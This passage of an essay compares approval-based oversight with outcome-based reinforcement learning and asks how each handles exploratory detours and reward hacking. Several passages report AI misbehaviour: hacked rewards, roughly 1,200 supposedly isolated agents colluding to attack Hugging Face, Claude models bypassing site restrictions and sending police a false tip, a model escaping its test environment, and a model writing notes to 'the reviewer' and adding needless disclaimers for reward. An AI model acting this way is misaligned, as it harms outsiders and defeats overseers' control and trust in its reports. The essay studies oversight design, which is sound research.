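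Byrnes agrees that the design achieves its narrow aim. Training never rewards a series of real actions for their results, so it can't gradually teach a system to grab money or influence. He is more worried about what long periods of isolated thinking would teach. To write better proposals, a system would learn to plan ahead, invent strategies and work out how the overseer will judge it. If it also developed long-term goals of its own, it could use the same skills to write a proposal that was the first step of a harmful plan. Karnofsky, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks this is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding systems for unintended results. Their disagreement is mostly about where dangerous goals come from, which experiments on detours can't settle.

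### Six ways to construct approval

An overseer can also keep judging every step but get better at predicting each step's consequences. The MONA paper lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table below applies them to a case where the overseer has never used a profiler and the agent could either build one or rig the timer.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Does the profiler earn credit? | Does rigging the timer earn credit? |
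|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | No | No |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | If its use is clear | Only if it looks useful |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Yes, if the predictor sees its use | If the predictor foresees the high score |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | If they manage to use it | If they rely on the rigged timer without knowing |
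| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Yes, if it works there | Yes, if the simulator includes the timer |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Yes, if it works | Yes |

The first method is the safest and the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. The second needs only an overseer who can see why a plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments.

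With the third method, the agent can use any strategy that the predictor understands, even if the overseer doesn't. The predictor could be a research team or a market in which traders bet on the result. But the predictor may not share the overseer's aims. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the loan task, traders might notice the applicant's nationality hidden in the tone of a summary. They would correctly predict a high reward without mentioning why, and the overseer would approve the hack. If the market pays traders according to the measured reward, a trader who foresees a hack profits as much as one who foresees honest success.

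From the fourth method on, measured results set the approval directly. An overseer who finishes the task in a simulator may discover that the profiler helps, even if they hadn't expected it to. The fourth method prevents hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but it rewards the agent for steering the overseer into completing one by accident, as happened when a frozen model finished the loan task. With the fifth method, the agent completes the task, so it can use strategies that no person could carry out, as well as any hack that works in the simulator. This method protects only against hacks that depend on real-world features the simulator lacks. The last method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and Farquhar and colleagues say it has no benefit.

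Nobody seems to have measured how much capability each move down the list recovers. Farquhar and colleagues derive the order by reasoning and leave testing it in a realistic setting to later researchers. The order also doesn't always hold for detours. An overseer who finishes the task alone but can't read a profiler's output would give no credit for using the profiler, whereas a research team might recognize its value at once.

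Overseers can improve their forecasts considerably without using the agent's results. Approval doesn't have to be quick, because a developer can collect it before training and use it later. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a single judgment could involve a tournament between predictors or an entire research project.

### Counting early steps less

Exploration often comes early in a task, so a developer could give early steps less weight. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *P2S* with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that answered questions about written passages. The model first wrote several solutions after seeing the right answer, and a program chose as the reference the one that made that answer most probable. In the model's own attempts, a step scored well if it made the rest of the reference solution more probable.

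Zhong and colleagues gave later steps more weight to allow a "grace period" for analyzing the problem and correcting early missteps. Suppose four steps score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.5, but weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 raise it to 0.72, so the slow start lowers the model's score less.

The step scores seem to have helped only with the weighting. On a reading test that requires arithmetic and sorting, the full method averaged 70.7 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 percent with equal weights and 68.4 percent for training with no step scores. These figures come from one random seed, so the 0.4-point difference between the last two means little, but the 2.7-point gain from the weighting is harder to dismiss.

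The method also protects detours by using step scores only when all the model's attempts at a question fail. If any attempt succeeds, only the result determines the reward, so a wrong turn on the way to a right answer is not penalized. When Zhong and colleagues instead added the step and result rewards together, accuracy fell to 69.9 percent.

Lower weights would not help under myopic training. Suppose the overseer scores the profiler −1 and a small edit +0.5. Multiplying both scores by 0.1 gives −0.1 and +0.05, so the edit still scores higher. The grace period works in *P2S* because training combines the scores into one reward for the whole attempt, so later steps can make up for earlier ones. For the same reason, an agent could use its early steps to set up a reward hack and collect the reward later. The reference solution also requires a known answer, which open-ended research doesn't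 have.

### Paying for novelty

A developer can also reward exploration with a bonus. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems and gave a bonus to correct solutions that differed from earlier ones. A program converts each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the most similar earlier solution to the same problem. A similarity of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, and a similarity of 0.4 earns 0.6. This is much like novelty search with one neighbor, except that wrong answers get no bonus.

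The method has a second part for problems that the model fails in every attempt. It picks a partial solution that the model wrote with relatively little uncertainty and has the model continue from there. Hu and colleagues tested each part separately on six sets of problems:

| Training method | Accuracy on one attempt | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards alone | 47.1% | 66.4% |
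| With restarts from partial solutions | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| With the novelty bonus | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| With both | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| With both, and a bonus five times as large | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The bonus raised both measures, so the model found more varied solutions without losing accuracy. It therefore counteracts the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw in ordinary outcome-based training, although Hu and colleagues tested no more than 16 attempts per problem. The gains were smaller with a second model, at 1.0 point on one attempt and 2.6 points on 16. The largest bonus made the model worse than one trained on outcomes alone. Mixing novelty with fitness in evolutionary search had a similar effect, helping unless novelty dominated.

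The result also depended on how the program measured difference. When it counted new sequences of four words instead of comparing meanings, the share of problems solved in 16 attempts fell from 73.2 to 68.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can produce many new word sequences by paraphrasing the same solution.

The bonus requires no foresight from an overseer, because the program awards it only after checking the answer. It therefore works well for mathematics with an answer key, but poorly for tasks where the agent can corrupt the check. If an agent could fool the timer in the slow program task, the bonus would reward it for finding new ways to do so. The bonus also doesn't reward a promising detour in an attempt that fails.

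### Models of what people find interesting

Formulas for novelty tend to reward trivial differences. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of a robot that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is new and the robot can learn it, so a novelty score or a measure of learning progress would keep rewarding the robot. Zhang and colleagues replaced the formula with a language model, on the theory that a model trained on human writing has learned what people find interesting.

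Zhang and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. The agent could practice 15 varied tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The researchers added 90 boring variations, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. One version of the training chose tasks at random. Another favored tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. *OMNI* did the same but also showed a language model what the agent could already do and asked which tasks would be interesting to learn next. Tasks the model labeled boring became a thousand times less likely to be chosen.

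Zhang and colleagues ran each version ten times and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. They also tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions and 1,364 tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned:

| How training chose tasks | Crafter, varied tasks (of 15) | Crafter, varied and boring tasks (of 105) | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
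| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 | 8 |

The agent learned more tasks even when the count included the boring ones it rarely practiced, so skills from the varied tasks evidently carried over. The language model's choices worked almost as well as a perfect filter that Zhang and colleagues built for comparison. But they had deliberately created the boring tasks by repeating, combining or renaming the varied ones. Spotting a repeat is much easier than judging unfamiliar research, which language models have done poorly.

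The language model in *OMNI* chooses which tasks the agent practices but doesn't score its steps. If it wrongly dismisses a task, the agent loses practice time, but training doesn't teach the agent to avoid any particular action. An unreliable judge therefore does less harm choosing tasks than scoring steps. Within a task, the agent still learns from measured success, so the method adds no protection against reward hacking. It could even add a risk, because in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, GPT-4 both proposed tasks and wrote the code that checked them, and an agent could earn reward by exploiting mistakes in that code.

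A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second judgment after a language model invents a task. A model is prompted to compare the task with the most similar ones in an archive and decide whether it is still interesting. The model can't read the entire archive while it invents tasks, and models are often better at judging a finished idea than at coming up with one. An overseer of research agents could use a similar comparison to tell a new line of inquiry from a reworded old one.

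### Putting a price on information

An overseer can also approve a detour for the information it is likely to bring, as with the $225 safety standard, and can calculate how much that information is worth. Suppose any one of three parts could be making the program slow, and the overseer puts the chances at 50, 30 and 20 percent. The agent has time to rewrite only one part, and rewriting the right one is worth 100. Without more information, the agent should rewrite the first part, which is worth 50 on average. The overseer can now work out how much a profiler would add, assuming that when it is wrong, it points to either of the other two parts with equal probability:

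| How often the profiler finds the right part | Average value with the profiler | Most that the profiler is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 |
| 70% | 70 | 20 |
| 40% | 50 | 0 |

Information has value only if it could change what the agent does next. A profiler that is right 40 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the agent should rewrite the first part whichever part the profiler identifies, but one that is right 70 percent of the time is worth building if it costs less than 20. The overseer can use this test to reject busywork and to justify approving a detour that produces no speedup by itself.

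The overseer needs only a reasonable idea of how uncertain they are, how reliable the measurement is and how much it matters to get the decision right, not knowledge of which part is slow. This approval doesn't depend on what the agent later achieves, so it fits the second method on Farquhar and colleagues' list and keeps MONA's protection against multi-step hacks.

This goes wrong mainly when the overseer is overconfident. An overseer who is 95 percent sure that the first part is slow would value a perfect profiler at no more than 5. If the real chance is 50 percent, the overseer will reject measurements worth ten times that estimate. Experts who trust familiar explanations too readily would make this mistake repeatedly.

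Byrnes's objection still applies, because the overseer can't observe how uncertain the agent is. Some information is also useful mainly for cheating. An overseer who approved all measurements would approve a close study of how the final evaluator times the program. Requiring the agent to name the decision that each measurement would affect could make such a study harder to justify.

### What each design asks the overseer to know

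| Design | What the overseer has to know |
|---|---|
| Veto | Which steps are unacceptable, even in disguise |
| Isolated thinking | Whether a finished proposal is good, without seeing how the agent reached it |
| Better forecasts | Where a step is likely to lead, or whom to ask |
| Less weight on early steps | The right answer, to build a reference solution |
| Novelty bonus | Whether the final answer is right |
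| Model of interest | Which tasks are worth practicing, and whether the agent succeeded |
| Approval for information | How uncertain the next decision is, and how much a measurement would help |

The measured gains all come from designs in which the agent learns mainly from results. *P2S*, *ExTra* and *OMNI* had answer keys or simulated worlds that could show whether the agent had succeeded. With such a reliable check, an overseer needs little foresight, but a developer also has less need for approval.

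If an agent could corrupt the check, the developer has to keep results out of the training signal. The remaining ways to allow detours are to let the agent think in isolation and make proposals small enough to evaluate, to use forecasts that don't depend on what the agent achieved, and to approve actions for the information they could provide. These methods can allow the use of the profiler, since a competent overseer can see why a measurement might help before knowing what it will show. But some moves have a value that no overseer or adviser sees in advance. An agent can learn to make them only if training rewards the result, which would also let it learn a hack that nobody foresaw.

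## Does slower discovery make supervised systems less competitive overall?

Under approval-based oversight, a system misses some exploratory detours, and the developer has to pay the overseer. But approval may prevent some reward hacking, and developers can use it to train systems for tasks where nobody can measure the result. Whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends mostly on the task.

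### Paying the overseer

Christiano's answer to the expense was that the overseer doesn't have to score everything. If one judgment costs ten times as much as one step by the agent, he argued, the developer should ask for judgments less than a tenth as often as the agent acts. The overseer then costs less than the agent does. Suppose a step costs $1, a judgment costs $10, and the developer has $1,100 to spend on training:

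| Share of steps scored | Steps the agent takes | Judgments it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 550 | 55 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

Scoring one step in ten cuts the agent's experience by half, and scoring every step cuts it to less than a tenth. With sparse scoring, the agent has to learn from many unscored steps, perhaps by using a low-compute model that predicts what the overseer would say. A critic doubted that this would keep up with ordinary training, because the agent would spend effort modeling its overseer and try fewer actions. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

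He treated missed detours as a separate problem. If a model trained on past data could predict that an action would turn out well and the overseer couldn't, the agent would have no incentive to act on that prediction. Consulting the overseer less often doesn't help with this, and spending less on the overseer can make it worse, since a hurried judge will probably overlook more. The specialists in Wen and colleagues' study spent roughly nine minutes per judgment. At that rate, a person would need 15 hours to score one attempt of 100 steps.

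A good overseer can also save more resources than the oversight uses. In the earlier example of a detour that an agent would find by chance once in 10,000 attempts, accurate approval reduced the search to about 40 attempts. Even if each attempt takes 11 times the resources when it is scored, those 40 use only as much as 440 unsupervised ones.

### Where a program can check the result

Approval-based oversight is at its greatest disadvantage in computer-checked mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof if every step follows from the ones before, even if the approach looks strange to a reader. Developers can train an agent on the checker's result, which the agent has little opportunity to fake as long as the theorem is stated correctly. Requiring approval would therefore add little protection against reward hacking but would still discourage every approach whose merit the overseer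 failed to see.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search by about 10,000 agents for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which model how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved in 88 hours that it can, under a smooth outside force. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

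The researchers asked some groups of agents to prove the Navier–Stokes problem and others to disprove it, and encouraged them to explore different approaches. They also set some easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction). When nearly 100 agents solved that question, the team moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later, the team used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the other groups.

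Someone was therefore judging unfinished work, at least to decide where to direct effort. OpenAI mentions monitoring and isolation but doesn't say how it rewarded the model in training or whether anything scored the agents' individual steps. The proof shows what a large search can find when a program can check the answer, but not whether agents trained on approval would have found less.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, which gives an idea of how much an overseer might have to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read them all. Only another model could score work on that scale, and language models have so far been unreliable judges of unfamiliar research.

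Slowing a discovery also does much less harm than missing it. If the search had taken twice as long, the proof would have been just as valid and would have arrived in a little over a week instead of four days. The delay would matter mainly in a race, which this was to some extent, since OpenAI started after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. But if training had taught the agents to avoid the approach that worked, a longer search might not have helped.

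Many tasks with a measurable result are less secure than a Lean proof, because the agent can interfere with the measurement. This is why the MONA agents that wrote their own tests did better on held-out tests than agents trained on outcomes. Where developers can't protect the measurement, outcome-based training may lose the advantage that freedom to explore was supposed to give it.

### Where results come late or never

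Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues that approval can make AI more capable on some tasks, such as predicting the long-term effects of vaccines, planning for institutions, making policy and doing AI alignment research. Collecting outcome data for these tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". For example, a developer who rewards 30-year forecasts for accuracy has to wait 30 years to score the first one.

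People already trust some work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought similarly proposes dividing long tasks into short ones that a person can demonstrate or judge. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could search for studies, check whether the participants resembled that person, discard badly designed trials and combine the rest. An overseer can judge each step without knowing whether the supplements work.

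On tasks with no outcomes to train on, missed detours can't make approval less competitive than outcome-based training. They can still make the work worse, possibly without anyone ever noticing. Wen and colleagues found that their specialists predicted research results no better than a coin toss, but they could check this only because the experiments had been run. An equally bad overseer of 30-year forecasts would get no such correction. Ought makes a good argument that approval can be applied to these tasks, but that doesn't mean AI systems trained this way will do them well.

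Ought also suggests a compromise for a system that advises businesses. The overseer selects the actions that look good in advance, and a model that predicts long-term results chooses among those that look about equally good. The system could then still take a detour that the overseer rates as highly as the direct route, but not one that the overseer has rejected.

Even supporters of approval-based oversight expected it to face strong competition. Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together on that measure, but the parts then no longer make sense separately. This happened in both computer vision and language processing. Ought hoped that advanced systems built from understandable parts could resist this, with one component reviewing proposed changes and rejecting any that improved a measure by making the parts' purposes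 less clear.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the essay, asked why the people maintaining such a system would include that rule. He wrote that in any real deployment they would face "strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". He thought modular systems might win on price instead, because many products could share the cost of training general components. A robotic arm, for example, could combine a general vision network with a general movement network. Another commenter replied that a system trained only on outcomes may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which its maintainers would want to avoid for their own sake.

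Vendrov's objection seems strongest where a usable measure exists, but it also applies somewhat where none does. A company selling 30-year forecasts could train its system on customers' ratings, or on forecasts that can be checked after 30 days. The system might then look better than a carefully supervised rival, and customers would have no results to check that impression against. So far, developers have mostly done what Vendrov expected, using step scores to supplement outcome rewards rather than replace them.

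### What free exploration has cost

Training on results also causes problems, and some became public in 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark with an automatic scorer, and some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about this at the time.

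The agents were good at taking detours, which they used in an attempt to cheat. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The same willingness to give up an immediate score makes exploration valuable in research.

Finding out what had happened was expensive too. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages.

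Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, in which Claude models got around restrictions on real websites or submitted a sensitive form when they should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, but some of the people affected disagreed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 a model assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police responded that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

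*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The ban stops harmless detours on the live web as well as harmful ones. A developer that gives its agents too much freedom may therefore later have to restrict them more bluntly than an overseer would have.

Unreliable rewards have slowed Anthropic's training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of a training run after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring programs its models learn from) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of them, including faulty tasks and hackable rewards. After the summer's security incidents, it also paused its riskier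 environments for several weeks. These delays belong in the comparison because a developer that uses outcome-based training has to keep checking that the outcomes it rewards reflect what it intended.

None of this shows that approval would have prevented the incidents. They happened during tests and internal use, and their causes included impossible tasks and what the models had learned in training. The best evidence for a link to training is an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models could hack. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

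Rewarding hacks can make a model more dangerous well beyond the original task, and approval is meant to avoid rewarding them. But Anthropic did not train a comparison model on approval, and repairing the 80 environments might have worked just as well. A judge's scores can also teach bad habits. The training run that Anthropic rolled back in February produced a model that wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty.

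Some of the costs fell on outsiders such as Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police. A developer that compares only its own bills and its own systems' performance will leave out those costs and undervalue approval, so approval can lose in the market even when it is the better choice for society.

### Do organizations already pay this tax?

In a 2023 discussion, one commentator accepted that requiring a supervisor to understand everything a more capable system does would impose a huge alignment tax. Judging the system by results alone would achieve far more, but would also make it easy to lose control. The commentator suggested it was encouraging that people already accept this tradeoff when they supervise one another. Society may lose most of what its most talented people could produce as a result, and organizations often decide that the alternative is worse.

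Byrnes, who doubts that a system trained on approval could get anything significant done, thought this understated the problem. He had never heard of a manager and an employee working together the way this kind of supervision requires. Someone else suggested the supervision might be more like a teacher checking the working in a math test, where the student has to justify an answer as well as give it.

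The math test is a good comparison when the whole justification fits on a page, but the justification for Byrnes's airplane project doesn't. Ordinary management also discourages exploration less than approval-based training does. A manager who thought a project was pointless can still promote the person responsible if it succeeds, whereas myopic training gives an agent no credit for later success. An employee can also take a wrongly rejected idea to another company, but an agent trained out of a useful habit may never propose the idea again.

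The comparison is more convincing as evidence that people sometimes accept large losses for control. Whether a company can do so depends partly on its competitors. An airline can bear the cost of safety inspections more easily when every other airline has to pay for them too. Ought thought that future norms and laws might help process-based systems similarly. Anthropic distinguishes between a company that puts safety ahead of speed in its own decisions and a field that slows down together, which it says would require governments and industry to coordinate. Under a shared rule, a developer using approval could miss some discoveries without falling behind rivals that would otherwise have made them.
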